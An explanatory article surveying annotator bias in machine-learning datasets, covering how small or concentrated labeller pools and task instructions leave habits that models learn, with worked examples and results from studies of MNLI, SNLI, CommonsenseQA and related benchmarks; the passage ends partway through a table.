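# Annotator bias from small labeller pools, and its effect on how models generalise

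## How labelled datasets are made, and by how many people

Annotator bias is any regularity in a dataset that comes from the annotators, the people who wrote or labelled it, and not from the task. Most machine-learning projects that need labelled data have to hire annotators. If a handful of them produce most of a dataset, their favourite phrasings and personal thresholds for applying a label appear throughout it. A model can then learn those habits instead of the task, do well on a test that the same people wrote, and do worse on anyone else's data. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, whether the annotators or their instructions are responsible, and whether having a small group of annotators is a fault at all.

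### Training, testing and generalisation

In supervised training, developers show a model many examples that pair an input x with the correct output y, called the label. The input might be a film review and the label "positive". A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions f(x) come close to the labels. A large enough model can memorise its examples, so success on them proves little. Developers therefore train the model on one part of the data, the training set, and measure its performance on the rest, the test set. A test set on which many groups compare their models is a benchmark. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reduces the method to "one simple trick", in which developers may do anything with the training set and models are ranked by their performance on the test set.

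A model generalises if it does well on examples that were not in its training data. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* use the usual definition of generalisation error, which is the average loss over future cases drawn from some distribution p(x, y). The loss, L(y, f(x)), measures how wrong a prediction is. Developers don't have access to p, so they estimate the generalisation error with the average loss over the M items of the test set, (1/M) Σ L(yₘ, f(xₘ)). This estimate is right on average only if the test items come from p. The notes call this "a big assumption, which is usually wrong", because the world changes after the test.

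A second reason to doubt a model's test score is that the same people often made both the training and test data. Most projects split their data at random, without regard to who made each example, so each annotator's work can end up in both sets. The test score then estimates how well the model will do on further examples from those particular people. An annotator-disjoint split puts all of each person's work in one set, so that the score reflects data from people whose work was not used in training.

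Large language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, which needs no labels. But people still supply the benchmarks and the preference judgements that developers use to tune chat models. The pool of raters who make those judgements can be small too.

### Writing examples and judging them

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) lists three kinds of annotation: labelling (which species is this plant?), evaluation (which of these two answers is better?) and production, in which the annotator creates new data such as a caption. For annotator bias, the important distinction is between the first two, which are forms of judging, and the third, which is writing.

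A judge works on existing material and contributes only a verdict. Several people can judge the same item, so a project can measure how much they agree and then combine their verdicts into one label. This step is called aggregation and is most often done by majority vote. Judges affect the data mainly through the thresholds they apply, such as how rude a comment must be before it counts as abuse.

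Annotators who write examples leave much more of themselves in a dataset than those who only judge them, including their vocabulary, sentence length, preferred topics and standard ways of making a wrong answer look wrong. Each item normally has one author. Others can check that a question has an answer, but the wording is still the author's. Agreement between annotators, the usual measure of quality, is of little use here, and Harvey and colleagues warn that it may not be meaningful at all for production tasks. Even when annotators only judge items, agreement can miss errors, because people who share a mistaken assumption will agree with one another.

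### Labels per item and the size of the pool

The annotator pool is everyone who contributed labels to a dataset. Its size is easy to confuse with the number of labels on each item. A project that wants three labels on each of 10,000 sentences can hire 300 people to label 100 sentences each, or three people to label all 10,000. Both datasets will have three labels per sentence, but the second will contain the views of only three people.

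*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of natural language processing research, reprints a well-documented case from a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues on online attacks. Haber's team hired fourteen annotators through the freelance platform Upwork to label 15,000 comments, with three labels on each. That makes 45,000 judgements, an average of more than 3,200 per person. Extra labels from the same fourteen people would average out lapses of attention, but would not correct for a threshold they all share for what counts as an attack.

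### Why projects end up with few annotators

Much annotation is crowdsourced, with projects posting small paid tasks for strangers on a marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The quality of the work varies a great deal, so projects screen workers. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how screening shrinks a pool. The researchers wanted people to judge machine-written summaries and admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Two hundred such workers took a qualification test, in which they rated summaries on six criteria and the researchers compared the ratings with their own. Sixty-two failed a simple check that they were reading the instructions, and only 26 did well enough to continue. Of those, 12 finished the next stage, which was about an hour of repetitive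 rating. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker found.

After spending that much on screening, a project has good reason to keep the people it found, and Zhang and colleagues put their twelve on a list for future tasks. The twelve agreed with one another more closely than three researchers did on the same rating work. On a later subset, however, they matched expert judgements less well than hoped, so screening for consistency did not guarantee that their ratings were correct.

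Six per cent is a low pass rate, but screening normally rejects many candidates. For *QuALITY* (2021), a benchmark of questions about long texts, 148 workers took a reading test and 45 passed. For *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark of social norms in physical situations, 33% of 350 candidates got through screening. *POQue* (2022), a dataset about the outcomes of everyday events, set no entrance test, on the grounds that an early misunderstanding might shut out capable people. Instead, it gave workers feedback to retain those who improved. It still required a record of 1,000 approved tasks and a 98% acceptance rate.

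Screening limits how many people can label a dataset, and the work is concentrated further because some of them do far more tasks than others. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), where workers marked the names of diseases, 346 people took the screening test and 145 passed and did some work. Of those, 23 completed more than 100 abstracts each, while 65 did ten or fewer. The busiest workers were also slightly more accurate, averaging 0.791 on the F score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, against 0.764 for all workers. A manager who looked only at quality would therefore have no reason to limit how much they did.

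### Three benchmarks and their writers

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, measured this concentration in three benchmarks where they could identify who wrote each example. All three are writing tasks, and researchers studying annotator bias have often returned to them since.

MNLI, the largest, tests natural language inference, the ability to tell how the meaning of one sentence bears on another. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, gave each worker a sentence from an existing source, the premise, and asked for three new sentences, the hypotheses. One had to be definitely correct given the premise (entailment), one possibly correct (neutral) and one definitely incorrect (contradiction). The worker therefore wrote each hypothesis to fit a label. For the premise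 "I am a lacto-vegetarian", a worker wrote "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." The final label is neutral, although one of the four other workers who judged the pair chose entailment. Other workers judged only the development and test items, about 40,000 of the 433,000 pairs. For each pair in the training data, a single person decided both the wording and the label. Williams and colleagues had no demographic information about any of their annotators.

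OpenBookQA consists of multiple-choice questions in elementary science. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, showed a worker one fact from a list of 1,326, such as that metal conducts heat. The worker had to combine it with a piece of common knowledge and write a question with four answers. One of the questions was "Which of these would let the most heat travel through?", with the options a new pair of jeans, a steel spoon, a cotton candy and a cotton hat. The worker then had to revise the question until two simple automatic solvers failed on it. Five other workers tried to answer it, and it was kept if at least four succeeded. This step removed 2,183 of 8,140 questions. Without being asked to, the writers also tended to put the correct answer first, and it was in position A in 69% of the questions. Mihaylov and colleagues removed this pattern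 by shuffling the answers, but patterns in wording are harder to remove.

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) tests everyday knowledge with questions that workers wrote from groups of related concepts in ConceptNet, a large database of commonsense relations. A worker might see "river" with "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", and had to write one question for each of the last three, with that concept as the only right answer. For "bridge", one worker asked where to stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet. Workers also added two more wrong answers to each question, one from ConceptNet and one they made up. A separate group verified the questions, and Talmor and colleagues kept only writers whose questions passed at least 75% of the time. Each question cost $0.33.

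The table uses the counts of Geva and colleagues. The last column adds up the shares they list for the five most productive writers.

| Benchmark | Examples | Annotators | Average per annotator | Share of the top writer | Share of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 1,059 | 9.6% | 22% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 65 | 24% | 53% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 84 | 17.1% | 70% |

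These figures differ slightly from those in the datasets' own papers, where Williams and colleagues count 387 annotators and Talmor and colleagues count 122 question writers. Talmor and colleagues nevertheless confirm the concentration, stating that ten workers wrote more than 85% of their questions.

If every annotator had written the same number of examples, the top five would account for about 1% of MNLI, 6% of OpenBookQA and 4% of CommonsenseQA. Because the work is so unevenly divided, the number of annotators overstates the variety in the data, which is closer to what a much smaller pool would produce. The work is spread most evenly in MNLI, but its busiest writer still produced roughly 38,600 examples, more than three times as many as the whole of CommonsenseQA.

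These pools were not unusual for their time. Geva and colleagues mention another project in which 99 workers wrote more than 100,000 examples, and they put the typical ratio at one annotator per 100 to 1,000 examples. Visual Genome, a collection of image descriptions, used 33,000 workers for 1.7 million examples, which shows that recruiting a broad pool is possible.

### What researchers disclose about their annotators

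To tell whether a dataset has this problem, a reader needs to know how many people labelled it and how the work was divided among them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues checked how often papers give these details. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract the facts about 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published in the main computational linguistics venues between 2018 and 2025. On a sample of 72 tasks that people had coded by hand, the model matched the agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human coders matched each other.

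Authors nearly always say something about how they recruited labellers (90.4% of tasks), even if only that they used crowdworkers or students. They report other details much less often.

| Detail | Reported, 2018–2021 | Reported, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Annotators per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| Items per annotator | 16.4% | 25.2% |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
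| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |

The true rates may be lower, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers by keywords such as "annotator" and "human evaluation", which they caution favours authors who put their annotation work in the foreground. Reporting was also thinner where people had judged model output than where they had built a dataset. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined human evaluations of long machine-written texts in 284 papers, all read by hand. Only around half of the papers included the guidelines that the evaluators had followed, even though the review gave credit for any information on a point, however slight.

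The kinds of people who annotate have also changed. Between the two periods in the table, the share of tasks using crowdsourcing fell from 46.7% to 25.0%, while the share given to other specified groups, such as students, experts and hired assistants, rose from 32.2% to 53.1%. These groups are probably smaller than an open crowd, though the survey does not compare their sizes.

Items per annotator is the most important row for judging how much of a dataset comes from a few people. Even in the later period, authors reported that figure for only a quarter of tasks, and an average would not show that one person had written a quarter of the dataset. Outsiders can seldom work out the skew themselves. Geva and colleagues had to get the annotator records for MNLI and CommonsenseQA from the researchers who had built them.

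## The view that a few annotators leave habits which models learn

In 2019 Geva and colleagues warned that a neural network can pick up an annotator's habits if that person "consistently uses language patterns that correlate with the labels". The argument depends on this correlation, because an annotator who often uses semicolons does no damage if they are equally common in right and wrong answers.

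In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) put more weight on effort than on personal style. People paid per task to write questions have a reason to save time, and psychologists have long studied the mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that people use to do so. An annotator might skim the passage, base every question on its first sentence, or reuse a format that worked before. The pattern is visible only across all the questions the person wrote, since each one can be acceptable on its own.

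Both groups trace the problem to the people who made the data and base their advice on that. Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on new annotators during data collection and using annotator-disjoint splits. *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) makes the same recommendation for questions about video, after finding that a model had learned to guess one annotator's answers in a way that did not carry over to others. Some dataset builders have followed this advice. The *QuALITY* team minimised the overlap in question writers between its training and test sets, so that a model would gain nothing from fitting one writer's style.

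### A favourite phrase

The simplest way for a habit to become a shortcut is for one annotator to use a phrase mostly with one label. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 statements, half true and half false. One annotator wrote 200 of the true statements and 200 of the false ones, and used "in most cases" in 140 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones. Nobody else used the phrase. Of the 160 statements that contain it, 140 (87.5%) are therefore true.

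Now take a model that has learned nothing about the subject except this. It answers "true" when it sees the phrase and guesses otherwise. On a random split, about 16% of the test statements contain the phrase, so its expected accuracy is

0.16 × 0.875 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.56

The model scores 50% on statements by new annotators, for whom the phrase doesn't predict the label, so the six extra points came entirely from one annotator's use of that phrase.

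Because so many true statements contain the phrase, 480 of the 840 statements without it are false. A model can therefore score higher by also answering "false" whenever the phrase is missing. This gets it 620 of the 1,000 right, or 62%, but it still scores 50% on balanced data from new people.

The gain depends on how much of the dataset the annotator wrote. If the same person had written 40 statements instead of 400, the phrase would have added 0.6 points instead of 6. Such small gains could add up if every annotator had a favourite phrase, but the model would have to learn each phrase from about sixteen examples. When a few annotators write most of the dataset, the model gets hundreds or thousands of examples of the same habit.

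Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked out what happens to a cue like this as a dataset grows. They start from the assumption that, in a real test of language understanding, no single word should predict the label by itself. In a task with two labels, each word should go with each label half the time. They then represent a biased writer as someone who draws examples from such a fair source but discards some of those that pair a particular word with the label "false", and draws again. If the writer discards a fraction r of them, the word goes with "true" with probability

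p = 1 / (2 − r)

Without bias, p is one half, and it rises to 1 as r rises to 1. The phrase in the example corresponds to r = 6/7, as if the writer had thrown away six of every seven false statements containing it. Gardner and colleagues use the model because its output resembles the biases researchers find in real datasets, though they don't believe people write this way.

Because the formula does not include the number of examples, collecting more data from the same writer leaves p unchanged and only shrinks the random variation around it. A slight bias that noise would hide in a small dataset therefore becomes a dependable cue in a large one. A writer with r = 0.1 gives a word a 52.6% association with "true". Detecting that bias under the strict significance threshold that Gardner and colleagues used would take roughly 9,000 occurrences of the word.

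They applied their test to SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs for the same inference task as MNLI, and found many more such words than earlier studies had. Some were common words such as "for" and "to", which were mildly correlated with the neutral label, or "there" and "near", which were mildly correlated with entailment. To see whether a trained model had learned these correlations, they gave it single words as input. Words with a strong statistical link to a label raised the model's confidence in that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with a weak link. On a second dataset, RTE, the difference was only 2 points.

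These results are good evidence that models learn weak links between words and labels. They are weaker evidence about individual annotators, because the analysis pools all of SNLI's writers and cannot separate one person's habits from shared ones. Gardner and colleagues list task instructions among the influences on writers' wording.

### A recognisable style and uneven labels

A model can also gain accuracy by identifying who wrote an example, even if no word is tied to a label. Suppose the same annotator has no favourite phrase but made 280 of their 400 statements true, while the other annotators made 220 of their 600 true. The dataset is still balanced. A model that can detect only whether this annotator wrote a statement can answer "true" when they did and "false" when they did not. It gets 280 + 380 = 660 of the 1,000 statements right, or 66%, without using their meaning.

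A model can use an author's identity to predict labels only if the author is recognisable and the author's labels are uneven. Projects can control the distribution of labels. MNLI's workers had to write equal numbers of examples for each label, so knowing the author is, by itself, almost no help in predicting the label. Shuffling the answers had the same effect in OpenBookQA.

### A personal threshold

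Annotators who only judge material can still leave a habit behind through the thresholds they apply. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example of the remark "You're being ridiculous", which one annotator always marks as offensive and another never does. Both annotators are consistent, but they have different thresholds for what counts as offensive.

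Suppose a strict and a lenient annotator disagree on one comment in five, always because it falls between their thresholds. A model that learned the strict annotator's rule perfectly would score 100% on that person's labels and 80% on the lenient annotator's. If the strict annotator had labelled all the data, a random split would not expose this gap, because the test labels would reflect the same threshold. If both had labelled part of the training data, the model would probably learn a threshold between theirs, but with only two annotators there is no reason to expect it to match what most people think.

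Several studies show that annotators' thresholds are stable enough to measure. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), the researchers fitted a statistical model that places every comment on a scale of hatefulness and gives every annotator a severity score. The severity estimates had a reliability of 94%, meaning nearly all the variation between them reflected real differences between annotators rather than estimation error.

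A single severity score can be too simple, though, because an annotator may be strict about one label and relaxed about another. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), a study of how people label moral themes in text, found one annotator who leaned towards the label "care" and against its opposite, "harm". It also found that annotators with similar leanings on care could have opposite leanings on fairness.

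Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, recovered such rules from labels alone. They listed 483 concepts relevant to safety, such as ammunition, and recorded which of them each text contained. For each annotator, they trained a very simple model to predict "safe" or "unsafe" from the concepts present, and it matched the annotator's labels more than 80% of the time. The annotators in that test were language models, whose rules may be more regular than a person's. Still, if a model this simple can learn an annotator's rule, a large neural network trained on the same labels presumably can too.

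Automated essay scoring offers more direct evidence. Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, used data from a large writing assessment to study whether scoring software learns effects such as severity (a tendency to give low marks) and centrality (a tendency to stay near the middle of the scale) from the people who graded its training essays. When the training grades contained these effects, the software's scores could reproduce them.

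### Telling a model who wrote each example

Geva and colleagues looked for annotator bias in the three writing benchmarks, OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MNLI. They used BERT, a Google language model that was then close to the best on all three and is very small by current standards.

In their first experiment, they put a code for the annotator in front of every example in the training and evaluation data, and compared the result with ordinary training. If the examples contained nothing personal, the code would not help. In the second, they removed the code and trained BERT to identify the author from the text, choosing among the five most productive annotators and "other". The table gives both sets of results. The recognition score is F1, which penalises both missed and false attributions and has a maximum of 1.

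| Benchmark | Accuracy without annotator code | Accuracy with code | p-value of the gain | Recognition of productive annotators (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | 0.018 | 0.8 for the top writer |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | 0.12 | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | below 0.000001 | below 0.5 |

The code raised accuracy on all three benchmarks, although the CommonsenseQA gain is small enough that it could be due to chance. The MNLI gain is about the same size but much more certain, largely because MNLI has far more evaluation examples.

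BERT was best at identifying the writers of CommonsenseQA, where the code made no significant difference, and worst on MNLI, where the gain from the code was most certain. One possible explanation is that the code added little new information on CommonsenseQA, because BERT could already identify the writers from their text, but more on MNLI, where it could not.

The code's contribution on MNLI is less obvious. The writers' labels were balanced, so the code probably helped BERT interpret the text. One writer might consider a sentence only possibly correct when another would consider it definitely correct, and a model that knows the writer can adjust for that. If so, the writers differ in their threshold for "definitely correct", in a task where they write the examples themselves.

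A model that attributed every MNLI example to the busiest writer would have an F1 of only about 0.18 on that writer, so a recognition score below 0.5, though poor, can still be well above that baseline. A high score may not mean that BERT recognised anyone's style. CommonsenseQA's writers produced several questions from each group of related concepts, so BERT could also have identified them by subject matter. Geva and colleagues found that BERT recognised people who had written many examples better than those who had written few. This fits the idea that habits are easier to learn when the writing is concentrated among fewer people, but any classifier would be expected to do better on categories with more examples.

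The first experiment shows that information about the writer would help a model that had it, and the second shows that the text often contains such information. Neither measures the harm to generalisation, which Geva and colleagues tested separately by keeping all of some writers' examples out of the training data.

### Tracking low-effort habits

To find out which habits cause the harm, Malaviya and colleagues collected a new dataset and recorded how the annotators worked. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 73 annotators read short Wikipedia passages and wrote 1,225 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The instructions asked for difficult questions that nobody could answer from the question or the passage alone. The interface logged keystrokes and working time, excluding time away from the screen. The researchers then calculated several measures for every question and averaged them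 for each annotator.

| Habit | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Spending little time | Working time, in some versions relative to the length of the passage |
| Making little effort | Length of the question and options, and the amount typed |
| Writing the right answer first | Whether the first option was correct |
| Using the start or end of the passage | Whether the answer matched words in the first or last sentence |
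| Repeating oneself | Average word overlap between the annotator's own questions |
| Copying | Length of the longest word sequence shared with the passage |

Annotators could have any of these habits without taking mental shortcuts. They may think for a long time and type little, or repeat a format because it works. To check whether the habits were related to mental shortcuts, Malaviya and colleagues used the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. They invited the 59 annotators who had written at least five questions, and 49 completed both a numerical and a verbal version. The researchers included the verbal version because the numerical puzzles partly measure mathematical skill. The habits correlated moderately with the test scores, and a single score combining all the habits had the strongest correlation.

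They then tried to answer the questions with partial-input models. These models see only part of each example, which is too little to answer the question properly, so they have to rely on whatever clues that part contains. Random guessing would score 25%.

| What the model could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and options, no passage | 42.4% |
| Passage and options, no question | 59.5% |
| Only the first and last sentences of the passage | 56.0% |
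| Only word overlap between the options and the text | 42.3% |

The annotators had tried to write hard questions, but a model could answer well over half of them correctly without seeing the questions. One of the researchers, taking at most 30 seconds to skim each passage, got 79.8% right.

Malaviya and colleagues ranked the annotators by how strongly they showed each habit. Their main result was that the restricted models did best on questions by the people at the top of each ranking, and less well as the group widened to include people with weaker habits. Putting the right answer first, repetition and copying were among the best predictors of the models' accuracy. Annotators' average time and effort correlated only weakly with it, so a project that rejects workers for being too fast could miss the habits that matter most. The ranking also held up on 1,982 questions from another research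 team that used passages from many sources. The exception was the habit of using the first or last sentence, which may suit the way Wikipedia articles are written.

The correlations were much weaker for single questions than for each person's averages. Averaging removes noise and would strengthen most correlations, so this doesn't prove that the habits belong to the person, but it does mean that reading questions one at a time is a bad way to find them. The researchers also couldn't predict when people would take shortcuts. The habits had little or no relation to the length of the passage, the number of people and places it named, or how many questions the annotator had already written.

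These findings support a somewhat different claim from Geva's. Malaviya and colleagues trained the restricted models on questions from an earlier project, so the models could not have learned these annotators' quirks. The shortcuts that worked must be ones that many people leave behind. The habits were also widespread among these annotators, with 68% in the top quarter for at least one of the six, though only 14% were in the top quarter for four or more. The annotators do seem to have caused the problem in this dataset, but a larger pool of equally hurried people would probably cause it too.

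### What partial-input models can show

A high partial-input score shows that part of the example gives away the answer, but not that a model given the whole example uses that shortcut. As *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out, the partial-input model is a different model, trained separately.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested how much a model given both sentences relies on artefacts in the hypothesis. On SNLI, a model given only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time, against 91% for one given both sentences. They chose test pairs that a simple model had answered correctly, which were the most likely to contain artefacts, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis that a little girl was riding her ox in a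 desert, they changed the setting in the premise from a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, to the middle of the Sahara.

A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the same answer as before the rewrite and be wrong. The full model was right on 76% to 90% of the rewritten pairs for five of the six kinds of label change, but on only 42% when the label went from neutral to entailment. Its average was 73%, well below its usual 91%, so the artefacts may still have influenced it somewhat, but it was clearly using the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a good partial-input score is only a warning sign.

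A poor score from a model given only part of each example does not show that a dataset is free of exploitable patterns. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes patterns that appear only when both parts are present. In SNLI, several pairs whose premise mentions a camera and whose hypothesis says that a child is crying are contradictions, presumably because children smile for photographs. Other hypotheses about a crying boy are entailments, so only a model given both sentences can exploit the pattern.

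### Recognising four people from their explanations

Geva's recognition experiment left open whether BERT was responding to an author's style or to the subject. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, could separate the two much better because they had several people's responses to the same items. In their main dataset, VariErr, four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs from MNLI and wrote a short explanation for each label.

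The four annotators differed in how they wrote and which labels they chose. One wrote the longest explanations, and another used the most first-person words and verbs such as "might" and "could". The annotator who chose neutral most often chose entailment least often. To check that these differences were not due to chance, Chen and colleagues shuffled the annotators' names within each item 5,000 times. The real differences between annotators were about six times as large as those after shuffling.

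They then trained classifiers to identify the author, using half the items for training and the other half for testing. Surface features such as length and punctuation gave 50.2% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. An embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, gave 41.9% when it covered the sentence pair as well as the response, because it mostly captured the topic.

Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted the topic. Let q be the embedding of the sentence pair and e the embedding of one annotator's label and explanation, both scaled to length 1. They kept

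e − (e · q) q

which is the part of the response that does not point in the same direction as the item. Some content remains, since an explanation has to mention what it explains. With this version, the classifier named the author of a single response 57.3% of the time.

Accuracy rose to 96.4% when the researchers averaged the embeddings of fifty responses by the same person. Averaging largely cancels out the topics, which vary from item to item, and leaves the person's habits. A classifier that used averages of twenty responses was still right 98% of the time after the researchers removed everything they could predict from length, punctuation, hedging and similar features, so surface style was not the whole explanation.

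On a second dataset, where four people rated how closely two questions paraphrased each other on a scale from −5 to 5, accuracy was 87.8% with one response and 100% with the average of ten. The ratings themselves probably helped, since one annotator gave low scores 59% of the time and another gave high scores 79% of the time.

### How much recognition matters

These results leave little doubt that annotators have stable, recognisable habits. Chen and colleagues did not test whether those habits distort a model trained on the annotators' data.

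Recognising an author helps a model only when the author's identity helps predict the label. If every author produced the same mix of labels and used words in the same way, identifying them would not improve the model's predictions. A model can also learn annotator bias without recognising anyone. It can learn that "in most cases" predicts the label "true" without knowing who uses the phrase, and it can learn a strict annotator's threshold from comments that the annotator labelled but did not write. BERT's poor recognition of MNLI's authors therefore does not prove that MNLI is free of annotator bias.

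The 96.4% figure also overstates what a model could use in practice. A model normally sees test questions one at a time, so the 57.3% for a single response is more relevant. Even that figure comes from telling four annotators apart, whereas MNLI had 380, and it relies on their explanations, which most datasets don't include.

Chew and colleagues used the same VariErr data to estimate how much the chance that a label departs from the consensus depends on the item, the annotator and the labelling session. The typical chance was about 18%. They estimate that it rises to about 23% for an annotator one standard deviation more prone to depart from the consensus, and to about 32% for an item one standard deviation more difficult. So although Chen's classifier could identify the annotators almost perfectly, differences between them affected this kind of error much less than differences between items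 did.

The results changed when Chew and colleagues used each annotator's own later judgement as the standard. Two months after the first round, the annotators reviewed the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them, and an answer counted as an error if the annotator who gave it now rejected it. By that measure, the differences between items almost disappeared and the differences between annotators were large. The study had only four annotators, so both estimates are weak evidence about people in general.

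## The view that the task instructions are to blame

Some artefacts appear across the work of hundreds of annotators, so one person's habits can't account for them. But those annotators share a task, and usually they all see the same version of it. The dataset's designer chooses what to ask for, how to explain it, which worked examples to give and how to lay out the screen. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, argue that much of the bias starts with these choices. They use the term instruction bias for patterns that annotators pick up from the examples in their instructions. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* uses a broader term, task design bias, and treats it as a source of disagreement separate from the annotators. The researchers behind the instruction and annotator explanations overlap, since Geva is an author of both Parmar's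 paper and the 2019 paper on annotator bias.

### Clues that many writers leave

In natural language inference, a model given only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always gives the most common label, which is right about a third of the time. Two groups tested this. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier based only on which words and pairs of adjacent words appear in the hypothesis. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network.

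| Dataset | Always the most common label | Word-based classifier, hypothesis only | Neural network, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as the training data | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Single words gave away many of the answers. For each word w and label l, Poliak and colleagues calculated

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

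which is the share of hypotheses containing the word that have that label. Among the SNLI hypotheses they examined, every one with "Nobody" was a contradiction, as were 88% of those with "sleeping" and 84% of those with "cat". "Tall" and "birthday" pointed to neutral, and "instrument" to entailment.

These words make sense as quick ways to do the writers' task. SNLI's premises are photo captions, which mostly describe people doing something, and an easy way to contradict any activity is to write that the person is asleep. Many of the photos show dogs, which probably explains why writers mentioned cats in contradictions. For a neutral hypothesis, writers often added a reason or a description that the caption didn't mention. For an entailment, they replaced a specific word such as "guitar" with a general one, or deleted words. Of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI, 8.8% contain only words from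 the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

A strategy that almost anyone would think of when given the same job explains such words better than one person's taste does. But this is an inference from the words themselves, because neither group separated the data by writer. Gururangan and colleagues also note that even the most telling words are not very frequent, which suggests that writers used several strategies.

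Some of the strategies may have come directly from SNLI's instructions, which contained one worked example. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the example entailment was "There are animals outdoors". The neutral hypothesis described puppies running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction put the pets on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" were later among the five words most strongly associated with entailment, and purpose clauses such as "to catch a stick" were typical of neutral hypotheses. The photographs could have produced some of these patterns without any example, and nobody collected a version of SNLI with a different example for comparison.

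Models did much better where these clues were available. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into those that the word-based classifier got right and those it got wrong. They then tested three inference models that were given both sentences. On SNLI, the best of them scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. Srikanth and Rudinger's later rewriting test showed that a model can also use the premise, so the gap doesn't mean that models ignore it.

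Poliak and colleagues also tested the hypothesis-only model on five datasets where people only judged ready-made sentence pairs. On three, it did no better than always choosing the most common label. It beat that baseline by 5 to 7 points on the other two, compared with about 35 on SNLI and 20 on MNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses. But it also gained 21 points on a dataset that researchers had converted automatically from older annotations, where it could often predict the label from general knowledge, such as that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Asking people to write hypotheses is therefore a major source of clues, but not the only one.

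### The same writer doing two tasks

The Story Cloze task, in which a model picks the right ending for a four-sentence story, comes closer to separating the writer's effect from the task's. Its designers had the same worker write both the right and the wrong ending for each story, so that differences in style between workers could not reveal the answer. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on the endings alone, using their length and short sequences of words and letters. It correctly classified 64.5% of single endings, and picked the right ending from a story's pair 72.4% of the time. Chance is 50% for both.

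Wrong endings more often started with a name and used more negative words such as "hates". Right endings used "and" more often. The workers changed their style depending on which kind of ending they had to write, and the designers' precaution against personal style didn't prevent that.

This is better evidence for the instructions view than the hypothesis-only results, because every worker wrote equal numbers of right and wrong endings. Personal habits could still have contributed. A worker who always made the wrong ending hateful, for example, would leave a clue that pairing the endings does not remove.

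### Copying the examples

Parmar and colleagues looked for direct evidence of copying in 14 benchmarks, most of them for question answering. The instructions typically contained around eight examples. The researchers read these, looked for repeated phrases of two or more words, merged similar ones and took the most frequent as the benchmark's dominant pattern. They then searched for that pattern in the data the annotators wrote.

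On average, the dominant pattern appeared in 72.7% of a benchmark's instruction examples and 60.5% of its collected items. The table shows six of the cases.

| Benchmark | Dominant pattern, including variants | Instruction examples | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoref | "What is the name" | 36.4% | 57% | 60% |
| DROP | "How many" yards, points, years etc. | 70% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
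| MC-TACO, event duration | "How long did" | 100% | none collected | 87.6% |
| ClariQ | "Are you", "Would you", "Do you" | 72.2% | 85.1% | 89% |
| HybridQA | "Which is" | 29.4% | 25.7% | 15.1% |
| MultiRC | "What is" | 14.3% | 38.4% | 41.5% |

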